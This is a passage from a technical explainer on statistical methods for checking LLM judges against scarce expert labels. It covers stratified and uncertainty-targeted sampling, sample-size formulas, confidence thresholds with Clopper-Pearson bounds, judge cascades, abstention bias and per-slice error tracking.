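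Uniform sampling alone can also do as well as mixing it with uncertainty-based sampling. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran Zrnic and Candès's code on a post-election survey. Using only a fixed labelling rate gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the original setting, which weighted uncertainty and the fixed rate equally. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, the fixed rate again did about as well or better.

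Sfyraki and Wang also proved that if a rule sets the chance of labelling each item before seeing it, and learns well from the earlier items and labels, it ends up at the constant rate that the budget allows. The proof doesn't cover rules that look at the current item, as uncertainty-driven sampling does, so the evidence against those comes from the experiments. There, both approaches beat uniform sampling with a predictor that never changed, which suggests that the gain came from retraining the predictor on the new labels and not from the choice of items.

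### What to group outputs by

Stratified sampling works best when the judge's error rate varies a lot between groups and little within them. The judge's stated confidence is an obvious basis for grouping. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* recommends using it only to form groups, without treating a confidence of 90% as a 90% chance of being right. The evaluator then weights each group's error rate by the group's size.

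The judge's verdict may be an even better guide. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026) had three open models grade how relevant documents were to search queries. A model's grade predicted its errors much better than the probability it assigned to that grade did. This is what we'd expect from a lenient judge, because most of its mistakes are among the outputs it accepts.

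Merlo and colleagues then drew existing human labels one at a time until the 95% margin for the judge's average error fell to 0.05 grade points. On one collection of news and government documents, reaching that margin for Llama 3.1 8B took about 1,045 labels with random sampling and 246 with grouping by grade. On a collection of web-search passages, grouping reduced the number less, from about 1,420 to 1,008. Grouping by the model's probability as well reduced the number by up to 86%, but less consistently.

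The same grouping made Cohen's kappa harder to estimate on the first collection. For Qwen3 30B, the number of labels needed rose from 950 to about 1,500. The judges had marked more than 85% of the documents irrelevant, which put most of the data in one group, and estimating kappa requires a fair number of labels from every group. An evaluator should therefore decide which statistic to report before choosing how to sample.

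### How many reviews to plan for

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the number of expert reviews as a sample-size calculation, like those for clinical trials. The judge scores all $N$ outputs and experts review $n$ of them. The evaluator first decides how many reviews, $n^*$, would give enough precision without a judge. With $R^2$ for the squared correlation between judge and experts, rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

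$$n = \frac{n^*(1-R^2)}{1 - R^2\,n^*/N}.$$

To match the precision of 200 reviews without a judge, the experts need to review 65 outputs if $R^2$ is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 outputs. As with PPI++, judging more outputs can't bring this below $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60. The judge from the 200-answer example has an $R^2$ of 0.36, so the experts would need to review 133.

The calculation depends on an estimate of $R^2$ from a pilot study, and small pilots can greatly overestimate it. If the evaluator plans 65 reviews for an $R^2$ of 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, the result will be only as precise as 106 reviews without a judge. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values.

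Kim also asks how to divide the reviews when the judge is better on some outputs than on others. In one example, the judge has an $R^2$ of 0.8 on 500 outputs and 0.3 on another 500. The plan with the fewest reviews takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. A plan that concentrates on the first group, which the judge already handles well, takes 150 from that group and 45 from the second, 195 in all.

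That contrast overstates the value of stratification, because a single sampling rate for all 1,000 outputs would need only about 102 reviews. In Kim's comparisons, the best stratified plan saved at most 12.9% over a single rate, when the groups' $R^2$ values were far apart (0.8 and 0.1). With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saved barely 2%. A bad allocation can therefore add far more reviews than a good one saves, and an evaluator who knows little about where the judge is weak loses little by sampling at random.

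### Samples chosen to represent the whole set

An evaluator deciding whether to use the judge at all may instead want to know how closely its scores track the experts'. This requires the labelled outputs to be representative. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud et al., NeurIPS 2025 workshop) compares seven ways of choosing them, including random sampling, picking outputs on which models disagree, and sampling across clusters of similar outputs. Clustering did best. With few labels, the best methods estimated the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, up to 41% more precisely than random sampling. The paper also derives the minimum number of labels needed for a given precision, assuming roughly normal scores.

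The group's later method, described in *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), uses other LLMs to find a representative sample. It draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and measures how well the judge agrees with several other models on each. The experts then label the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the full set. Across 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, this reduced the average error in the judge's estimated agreement with human raters by 18.7%, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

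The advantage is less certain for a single evaluation. The chosen subset gave a better estimate than a random one in only 53.8% of trials, and the two were about even with 50 labels. The method may mainly help by avoiding very unrepresentative samples, which would lower the average error without giving a better estimate in many more trials. Unlike random sampling, it does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. It works only if a subset that represents the judge's agreement with other models also represents its agreement with experts. This is least likely in an unfamiliar subject where all the models lack the same knowledge.

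### Disagreement among experts or ignorance of the judge

Correcting individual verdicts is also difficult because an output can look uncertain for two reasons. The experts may disagree about it, and more labels will only confirm that they are split. Alternatively, the judge may lack information about the experts' views, and a few labels would help a lot. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) proposes a way to distinguish the two cases and collect labels only for the second.

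In Lail's model, the judge predicts what share of experts would give each verdict. Call the true shares $p$ and the judge's prediction $\hat q$. A Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of shares that add up to 1, represents what the evaluator believes about $p$:

$$p \sim \text{Dir}(\lambda \hat q), \qquad p \mid c \sim \text{Dir}(\lambda \hat q + c).$$

The trust $\lambda$ is the number of expert labels the judge's prediction counts as, and $c$ is the number of expert labels each verdict has so far. If the judge predicts an even split and $\lambda$ is 5, the evaluator starts with the equivalent of 2.5 passes and 2.5 fails. If experts then label four outputs, all as passes, the counts become 6.5 and 2.5, and the estimated pass rate rises from 50% to 72%.

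A regression fitted to the labels already collected estimates how much to trust each of the judge's predictions, without changing the predictions themselves. Its inputs include the judge's stated confidence, how much the prediction changes between prompts, and how closely the output resembles ones that experts have labelled.

Let $m$ be the current estimate of the shares and $y$ the next expert label. The total uncertainty about that label splits exactly into two parts:

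$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)\mid c] + I(y;p\mid c).$$

$H$ is entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same verdict and highest when verdicts are evenly split. The first term on the right is the expected disagreement among the experts. The second, called mutual information, measures how much the evaluator would learn about $p$ from the next label, and it shrinks as labels accumulate.

Suppose one output has 50 labels, split evenly between pass and fail, and another has none, but the judge predicts an even split. With $\lambda$ at 5 for both, each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. The ignorance term is about 0.013 bits for the first output and 0.13 bits for the second. A new pass label would move the estimate from 50% to 51% for the first and to 58% for the second. Ranking by total uncertainty would treat the two outputs as equally worth labelling.

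#### Dice with known odds

Lail first tested the model where the truth was known exactly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how 100 rolls of each would fall. The descriptions ranged from giving no information about a die's bias to being very detailed, and up to ten actual rolls per die served as the expert labels.

Each of the two estimated components correlated mainly with the quantity it was meant to measure. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true spread of outcomes, which was used as a proxy for disagreement. Estimated disagreement had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the spread. However, the regression was given data on how informative each description was, and an evaluator with real outputs would have only a weaker signal. Total uncertainty also correlated nearly as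 well with error (0.57), because the judge tended to predict even odds when it had no relevant information.

The judge's stated confidence did not indicate how large its error was. With no information about the dice, its average error was 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 2, and its average confidence was 91 out of 100. With only the information that a die was weighted, the error was almost the same (0.54), but confidence fell to 0.4. With the fullest descriptions of the dice, the error was 0.007 and confidence was 15. Across individual dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors, and choosing low-confidence dice for labelling was no better than choosing at random.

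#### Human disagreement in ChaosNLI

The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people as implication, contradiction or neither. Lail revealed between zero and ten of these labels per pair, used various rules to pick a tenth of the pairs for further labelling, and measured how much closer this brought the estimated share of each label to its share in a separate half of the labels.

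| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most ignorance (mutual information) | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Most ignorance (expected gain from one label) | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Targeting ignorance removed 83% more error than targeting total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But the 15.0 figure comes from an exploratory comparison among seven rules. The comparison Lail planned in advance used the expected gain from one label. Its advantage over total uncertainty was 4.5, with an interval from −2.2 to 9.4.

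The model also failed to beat the simple rule of labelling the pairs with the fewest labels first (difference 0.7, interval −6.3 to 7.1). The regression assigned almost the same trust to every pair, equivalent to about five labels, so its ranking mostly followed the label counts. The ChaosNLI results therefore show that evaluators shouldn't keep collecting labels for outputs that already have many, but they give little evidence that the model can identify subjects unfamiliar to the judge. Lail says testing this would require data in which the judge's familiarity varies, with the comparison against the simple rule fixed beforehand.

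If no output has any labels yet, label counts can't help choose between outputs. If the trust is also about the same everywhere, ranking by ignorance gives nearly the same order as ranking by total uncertainty. The method would be most useful for a mix of familiar and unfamiliar subjects, if the regression had a good signal for telling them apart.

### Physicians reviewing disputed labels

Disagreement between two automated systems can also direct experts to likely mistakes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik et al., 2025) used this method on MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had helped to produce the benchmark's reference labels. Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and a code tool, recalculate the 1,047 test labels without seeing the originals. They ran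 it five times per case and generally required at least four runs to agree on a new label.

In 286 cases, the new label differed from the original by more than 5% or the note didn't support any answer. Three physicians then worked out the scores for 50 of the most disputed of these cases, with one physician per case. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the original in 10, so they found mistakes in 40 of the 50 original labels. If about 27% of all the labels are wrong, as the 286 flags suggest, reviewing 50 randomly chosen cases would have found about 14 mistakes.

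Because of those mistakes, leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the benchmark's original labels than against the corrected ones.

The physicians' 20% agreement with the original labels covers only the most disputed cases, not the whole benchmark. For a rough overall comparison, Ye and colleagues assumed that the original labels were right in all 761 unflagged cases, deliberately favouring the original benchmark. But the physicians relabelled none of those cases, and in 160 of them the five runs had not agreed on an answer. If GPT-4 and Gemini misread a scoring rule in the same way, their labels would match and the case would not be flagged. A physician could have checked a random 50 of the 761. If all 50 labels had been right, Ye and colleagues could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of the unflagged labels were wrong.

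## Letting the judge decline to give a verdict

When experts can't check every doubtful verdict, an evaluator can have the judge withhold some. In selective evaluation, a verdict counts only if a confidence score reaches a threshold. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, write this as

$$f_\lambda(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{no verdict} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

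where $f(x)$ is the judge's verdict on output $x$, $c(x)$ is the confidence score and $\lambda$ is the threshold. A higher threshold should leave fewer errors among the verdicts the evaluator keeps. It also lowers coverage, the share of outputs that get a verdict.

### Abstentions, ties and conflicting evidence

Unlike an abstention, a judgment that two answers are equally good is a verdict that experts can confirm or reject. Ties can be mistaken for abstentions when the prompt offers no tie option, because the judge has to split its probability between two equally good answers, and the low confidence leads to an abstention. Dropping those pairs exaggerates the difference between candidate systems. A system that wins 30 of 100 pairs, loses 20 and ties 50 would appear to win 60% of the time.

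Judges also often fail to answer that the evidence conflicts when that is the right verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied fact-checking tasks with four labels: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, so a confidence threshold would almost certainly not have filtered out the verdict.

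Four individual judges picked a side on 21% to 48% of the 150 claims labelled as conflicting, although the prompt described that label in detail and gave three examples of it. In a fresh conversation, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims where they had picked a side. An evaluator can therefore catch some of these errors by asking separately whether the evidence points both ways. (Nobody has independently checked the benchmark's "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

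### Setting the threshold

Choosing the threshold requires a calibration set and two numbers. $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate among kept verdicts, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of exceeding $\alpha$ because the calibration set happened to be unrepresentative. With $\alpha$ = 10% and $\delta$ = 5%, the procedure is as follows.

1. List some thresholds from strict to lenient before looking at the labels.
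2. At the strictest threshold, count the calibration outputs whose verdicts pass, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is at most 10%, move to the next threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The upper bound comes from Clopper and Pearson's exact method. It is the largest error rate $R$ at which seeing $k$ errors or fewer would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

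$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

With no errors, the probability is $(1-R)^n$, so the bound is $1 - \delta^{1/n}$. An evaluator needs 29 kept verdicts without an error to show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. One error raises these numbers to 46 and 93, and two errors raise them to 61 and 124.

Suppose the judge from the 200-answer example, which disagreed with the experts on 24 answers, also gives a confidence score.

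| Threshold | Verdicts kept | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% | pass |
| 0.90 | 90 | 2 | 2.2% | 6.8% | pass |
| 0.80 | 130 | 6 | 4.6% | 8.9% | pass |
| 0.70 | 160 | 12 | 7.5% | 11.9% | fail |
| none | 200 | 24 | 12% | not tested | |

The evaluator uses a threshold of 0.80, which gives 65% coverage. The 0.70 threshold fails even though its observed error rate is below the 10% target, because 12 errors in 160 verdicts are compatible with a true rate above the target.

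Testing several thresholds normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, but the stopping rule prevents this. The procedure can end on a threshold with a true error rate above 10% only if it passed the first such threshold on the list, and the bound limits the chance of that to 5%. Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing.

### Measuring confidence

A guarantee of this kind is possible with any confidence score, but a poor score leaves few verdicts to keep. A common measure of score quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5 the score carries no information, so any threshold would remove correct and wrong verdicts in equal proportion and leave the error rate unchanged.

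The simplest approach, asking the judge how confident it is, is unreliable because a judge can report high confidence about something it has no information about, as the dice experiment showed. Telling the judge to say when it can't decide is also unreliable. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the supplied context is insufficient.

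For judges that reveal their token probabilities, the evaluator can use the probability of the chosen verdict. This works better, but in pairwise comparison it is vulnerable to the effect of answer order. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, therefore run each comparison in both orders and average the probability that the judge prefers answer A:

$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{fwd}} + p_{\text{rev}}), \qquad s = -\left[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\right].$$

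The entropy $s$ is an uncertainty score, highest when $\bar p$ is 0.5. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.15 when it comes second. The judge would look very confident from the first run alone, but the average is 0.55, where the entropy is close to its maximum. If the judge gives 0.95 both times, the entropy stays low.

Jung and colleagues estimate the judge's confidence with simulated annotators. They show the judge five examples of one person's preferences and ask it to predict that person's choice, repeat this with examples from four other people, and average the probabilities. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval, the average gap between confidence and actual agreement fell from about 22 percentage points to 9.5. But with randomly labelled examples, the gap was still only 11.3 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging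 over varied prompts rather than from information about people's preferences.

Badshah and colleagues compared the measures on MT-Bench. The table gives the AUROC for two Qwen2.5 judges.

| Confidence measure | 7B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Same winner in both orders | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Probability, one order | 0.66 | 0.70 |
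| Probability, averaged over both orders | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Simulated annotators did worse here than a single probability, the opposite of what Jung and colleagues found. One possible reason is that this version counted the five simulated annotators' votes, which gives a much coarser score than averaging their probabilities.

Confidence scores become less useful when the judge has to pick the best of many answers, because the judge spreads its probability over all of them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with humans. For Qwen2.5-72B on a set of summaries, this happened for 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with twenty. A useless score would give about 50%. The paper's remedy is to make a shortlist that probably contains the best answer,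 then either pick from it or abstain. Either stage can fail, so a 90% target at each guarantees only 81% agreement overall.

### Passing declined outputs to a stronger judge

An output that one judge declines can go to a stronger, more expensive one. In Jung and colleagues' cascade, the evaluator sets the first judge's threshold on the whole calibration set. The evaluator sets each later judge's threshold on only the calibration outputs that every earlier judge declined, since those are the kind it will receive. With three judges, each threshold gets a third of the permitted risk $\delta$. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so if each is below the target, the cascade's rate is too.

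The judges were Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, all long out of date. Each experiment used 500 calibration labels and was repeated on 1,000 random splits of the data. The aim was to reach the target level of agreement with humans in at least 90% of the splits. The table shows results on Chatbot Arena with a target of 85%.

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
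| GPT-4 Turbo, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, keep verdicts with confidence of at least 0.85 | 95% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold from observed error rate | 61% | 54% |
| Cascade, threshold from upper bound | 63% | 91% |

The third row shows the value of the upper bound. When a threshold was chosen because the observed error rate was just under the target, it missed the target almost half the time. The cascade also kept costs down, because GPT-4 Turbo decided only 17.5% of the outputs that got a verdict.

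Human raters agreed less often on the pairs the cascade declined (0.82, against 0.90 on the others). Some abstentions therefore indicate that more than one verdict is defensible, and a stronger judge may do no better on those pairs.

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) retested the cascade with newer open models, the same 85% target and simulated annotators. The cascade met the target in about 90% of splits on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, but in only 73.6% on a set of summaries and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. They attribute the failures to confidence scores that did not rise steadily with human agreement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the stopping rule should be valid whatever the order of the error rates, and a bad order should only reduce coverage.

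Jin and colleagues then trained a small network on about 3,000 extra examples per dataset to predict when the judge would agree with humans. This raised the success rates to 79.2% and 51.6%, still well short of 90%. An evaluator should therefore set aside some labelled outputs to check that the chosen threshold meets its target.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the outputs that every judge declines. If someone else decides those, the error rate that matters is the whole system's, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* points out. Suppose a judge decides 700 of 1,000 outputs with a 5% error rate, and a second judge has to decide the other 300 and gets 30% of them wrong. Together they make 35 + 90 = 125 errors, a rate of 12.5%.

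### A weaker guarantee with higher coverage

The Clopper-Pearson bound is cautious, and this costs coverage. SCOPE uses a looser rule. Let $E_i$ be 1 if the judge's verdict on calibration output $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The evaluator uses the most lenient threshold at which

$$\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} (E_i - \alpha) \le -1.$$

With a 10% target, each correct verdict lowers the sum by 0.1 and each error raises it by 0.9. The rule requires at least $(k+1)/\alpha$ kept verdicts when $k$ of them are wrong. This is 10 verdicts with no errors, 20 with one and 30 with two, compared with 29, 46 and 61 under the exact bound. In the 200-answer example, the 0.70 threshold now passes because it keeps 160 verdicts, and 12 errors require only 130. Coverage rises from 65% to 80%.

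In return, SCOPE's guarantee is weaker. The exact bound limits how often a calibration set will lead to a bad threshold, whereas SCOPE is meant to keep the error rate below the target on average over many possible calibration sets. The error rate with the threshold from any one set may well exceed the target. The proof also appears to have a gap, because it treats a new output as interchangeable with the calibration outputs even after the threshold has been fitted to them, and a fitted threshold tends to do slightly better on the data used to choose it.

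In practice, the average stayed just within the target. On three benchmarks, with a 10% target and 1,000 calibration labels, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges. Coverage varied far more:

| Judge | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% | 43% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 58% | 94% |

Without abstention, these judges were wrong on 13% to 27% of comparisons. A 5% error target on MT-Bench reduced coverage to 2% of comparisons for the smaller judge and 7% for the larger. The experiments excluded ties, so coverage would probably be lower on ordinary data, where some pairs have no better answer.

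### Searching the web before abstaining

A judge that lacks a fact may be able to look it up instead of abstaining. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives the judge two chances to decide whether an answer is correct. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a program searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The judge then tries again and abstains if its uncertainty exceeds a second threshold.

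The experiments used small open judges and four sets of factual questions, with 1,000 labelled answers for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The table shows the Qwen3-8B judge's coverage for answers from two candidate systems, at a target error rate of 20%.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B answers: no search | Qwen3-8B answers: with search | Llama 3.1 70B answers: no search | Llama 3.1 70B answers: with search |
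|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 22% | 47% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 27% | 47% |

The average error rate was at or below the target in every test. But a 20% target is lenient, and at a 10% target the judge's coverage of Qwen3-8B's answers fell to 2% on NQ-Open and 4% on HotpotQA. Another language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so the error rates measure disagreement with that model, not with experts.

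Much of the gain came from changing the prompt rather than from the search results. As a control, Badshah and colleagues ran the second prompt with the space for search results left empty. On HotpotQA, coverage at the 20% target was 5% with the first prompt, 57% with the empty second prompt and 74% with real results. The second prompt may have helped by making the judge's probabilities more informative.

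Search also can't correct an error the judge is confident about, because the program searches only when the judge is uncertain. One judge accepted "Chad" as the North African country with a plain green flag, explaining that Chad's flag is a solid green rectangle. It rejected the answer when given search results that described Libya's old flag, but in normal use it would have received those results only if its confidence in the first verdict had fallen below the threshold.

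The web changes too, so a threshold set with one month's search results might fail on later results. When the team repeated the searches about three months later, fewer than half of the pages were the same, but the error rates stayed below their targets.

#### The cost of trying many thresholds

Pairs of thresholds have no single order from strict to lenient, so the team tried every pair of uncertainty values in the calibration data. Among the pairs whose upper bound met the target, they picked the one with the highest coverage. The bound is valid for a pair chosen in advance, but with up to a million pairs to choose from, some may pass by luck.

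The standard correction divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. For a million pairs, this raises the number of error-free verdicts needed for a 20% target from 14 to 76. The correction reduced Qwen3-8B's coverage of its own answers from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA, from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, and from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open.

These corrected figures are too pessimistic, because neighbouring pairs keep nearly the same verdicts and so don't give a million independent chances to pass by luck. Without the correction, the average error rate still stayed below the target, but the thresholds behind the table's coverage figures have no strict guarantee. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing a pair on half of the calibration set and testing only that pair on the other half.

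### Where the guarantee stops

Even a valid guarantee covers only the average over kept verdicts. Suppose a judge keeps 1,000 verdicts, 900 on familiar subjects with a 5% error rate and 100 on an unfamiliar one with a 55% error rate. That makes 45 + 55 = 100 errors, which meets a 10% target even though most of the verdicts on the unfamiliar subject are wrong. Detecting this requires measuring the error rate separately for each subject.

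A judge can also have a low error rate without catching any incorrect outputs. In the study of feedback on student programs, a judge that confidently accepted every comment would be wrong only 7.5% of the time. With 1,000 labels, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 9%, so it would meet a 10% target with full coverage. The evaluator should therefore set the target well below the share of incorrect outputs and also check specificity among the kept verdicts.

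If the judge is weak and the calibration set covers the difficult subject, the judge's errors raise the upper bound and the evaluator has to discard most of its verdicts, as happened on NQ-Open and HotpotQA. The evaluator learns that the judge is unreliable there, which is useful, but selective evaluation then saves the least expert time in the subjects where experts are most needed. Calibration also takes more labels. If a judge is confident about only a fifth of outputs, the evaluator needs about 295 labels to get 59 kept verdicts.

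A better confidence score helps if the judge has some relevant knowledge. When Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to Qwen3-8B to predict its own errors, coverage on HotpotQA at a 10% target rose from 4% to 44%.

#### Thresholds under distribution shift

All these guarantees assume that new outputs come from the same source as the calibration set. If the new outputs include a subject the judge is confidently wrong about, those errors pass the threshold and can't be detected from the scores.

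Small differences between the data used to set the thresholds and the data used to test them may do little harm. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The thresholds still met the target in more than 90% of splits, and coverage at the 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. But both sets of questions came from the same website, so the test provides little evidence about how the thresholds would perform on a new subject.

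*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested larger shifts with small models that choose from a fixed list of options, as a pass/fail judge does. Most of the tasks were ordinary classification. The shifts included new subjects, different proportions of each correct label, requests that fitted none of the options and changes to the option list. The team trained a simple model to predict errors from several signs of uncertainty, using ordinary data and examples from two other shifts. They proposed thresholds using one half of the calibration data and tested them on the other half.

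This method exceeded a 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. A threshold on the highest option probability exceeded it in 5 to 15. Saeed and colleagues aimed for 90% confidence, which would allow about three failures in 27 tests even without any shift, so 3 to 5 is fairly good. But they note that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data didn't include.

They also found a simple way to detect changes in label proportions. Comparing how often the model chose each label in its latest 50 decisions with its earlier rates detected 95% to 99% of these changes, while detectors based on confidence or on the content of the text missed them. For an LLM judge, this means tracking its acceptance rate. A sudden change may mean that the candidate system has improved or worsened, or that the judge is making different errors, and the evaluator needs new expert labels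 to find out which.

### Scoring a system when some verdicts are missing

When a judge abstains, averaging its remaining verdicts can also misstate a candidate system's overall accuracy, because the declined outputs are rarely typical. In the web search experiments, the Qwen3-8B judge gave a verdict on 82% of Qwen3-8B's NQ-Open answers but only 47% of Llama 3.1 70B's. A comparison of the two systems' remaining answers would use a different set of questions for each, probably the easier ones.

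The following example has two candidate systems that answer 1,000 questions each. For simplicity, every verdict the judge gives is right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a verdict | 800 | 500 |
| Correct among these | 600 (75%) | 360 (72%) |
| Answers without a verdict | 200 | 500 |
| Correct among these | 60 (30%) | 330 (66%) |
| True accuracy | 66% | 69% |

Dropping the declined answers puts A ahead by 3 points, although B is really 3 points better. With coverage $C$, and with $\theta_k$ and $\theta_d$ for the accuracy of the kept and declined answers, the bias is

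$$\theta_k - \theta = (1-C)(\theta_k - \theta_d).$$

The bias is 0.2 × 45 = 9 points for A and 0.5 × 6 = 3 points for B. It disappears only if the declined answers are as accurate as the others. Counting declined answers as wrong is worse, since it gives A 60% and B 36% and penalises B for answers that are hard for the judge to assess.

Without more labels, the evaluator can report only a range for each system's accuracy. A's accuracy would be 60% if all the answers the judge declined to grade were wrong, and 80% if they were all right. For B the range is 36% to 86%. If up to 10% of the verdicts the judge did give may also be wrong, the ranges widen to 52–88% for A and 31–91% for B, so the evaluator still can't tell which is more accurate.

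Experts can narrow these ranges by labelling a random sample of the declined answers. The evaluator then weights the kept and declined groups by size, as in stratified sampling. With 50 labels per system, sampling error among the declined answers adds about 2.5 points of uncertainty either way to A's score and 6.6 points to B's. System B needs many more labels for the same precision because the judge declined more of its answers. Experts also need to check a random sample of the kept verdicts, since real judges make mistakes there too.

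If the evaluator needs only the overall score, there is no reason for the judge to abstain. An unconfident verdict still carries some information, and PPI++ can use it with the others if experts label a random sample of all the outputs. Abstention is more useful when someone will act on individual verdicts, for example to decide which answers reach a user.

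## Tracking errors separately for each kind of output

A judge can meet an overall error target and still be wrong most of the time on one subject. A pooled error rate is just as poor at revealing a new problem. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of outputs of every kind, and its error rate then rises to 50% on a slice that makes up 5% of them. The pooled rate barely moves:

$$0.95 \times 10\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 12\%.$$

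If a judge's error rate rises from 10% to 50% on a kind of output that makes up 5% of the total, and stays at 10% on the rest, the expected number of errors in a random sample of 200 labelled outputs rises from 20 to 24. That increase is well within ordinary sampling variation. Ten labels from the affected kind of output would be far more informative. The chance of four or more errors in those ten is 1.3% at an error rate of 10% and 83% at 50%. Detecting the change in the overall error rate equally reliably would take about 2,400 random labels.

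### Choosing the slices

A slice is worth tracking if the judge's error rate is likely to differ there. To sample from the slice, the evaluator must also be able to assign outputs to it before an expert labels them. Topic, language, rubric criterion, candidate system, length and the judge's own verdict all meet this second condition, but the output's true correctness does not.

Output length can matter a great deal when the candidate system is an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of three judges that read records of agents using websites. The judges' sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of the records and only 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. Longer records may come from harder tasks, so length may not be the cause, but dividing outputs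 by length would still be useful.

Evaluators often check a judge in one language and then use it in others. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers, 23 of which compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. One team built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another study in the review found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when human opinions differed, most of all in languages with little training data or a non-Latin script, a pattern that labels in English would not have revealed.

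Judges' accuracy also varies by criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the correlation between judges and humans was 85% to 92% as high as the correlation between humans on task quality, but 49% to 66% as high on more subjective criteria. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a small study of 24 explanations of software failures, found that judges tracked human ratings well on causes and remedies but were too lenient about brevity. An evaluator without labels can look at where judges disagree with one another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges agreed fairly well on whether a model had refused a request but particularly poorly on cultural sensitivity, so it would be sensible to label cultural sensitivity first.

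Dividing outputs by the judge's verdict takes no extra work. In the 200-answer example, 16 of the 168 accepted answers were wrong (9.5%), and 8 of the 32 rejected answers were correct (25%). It also helps to track errors separately for each candidate system, since a judge can be much harsher on one system's correct answers than on another's.

### Confirming slices found in the data

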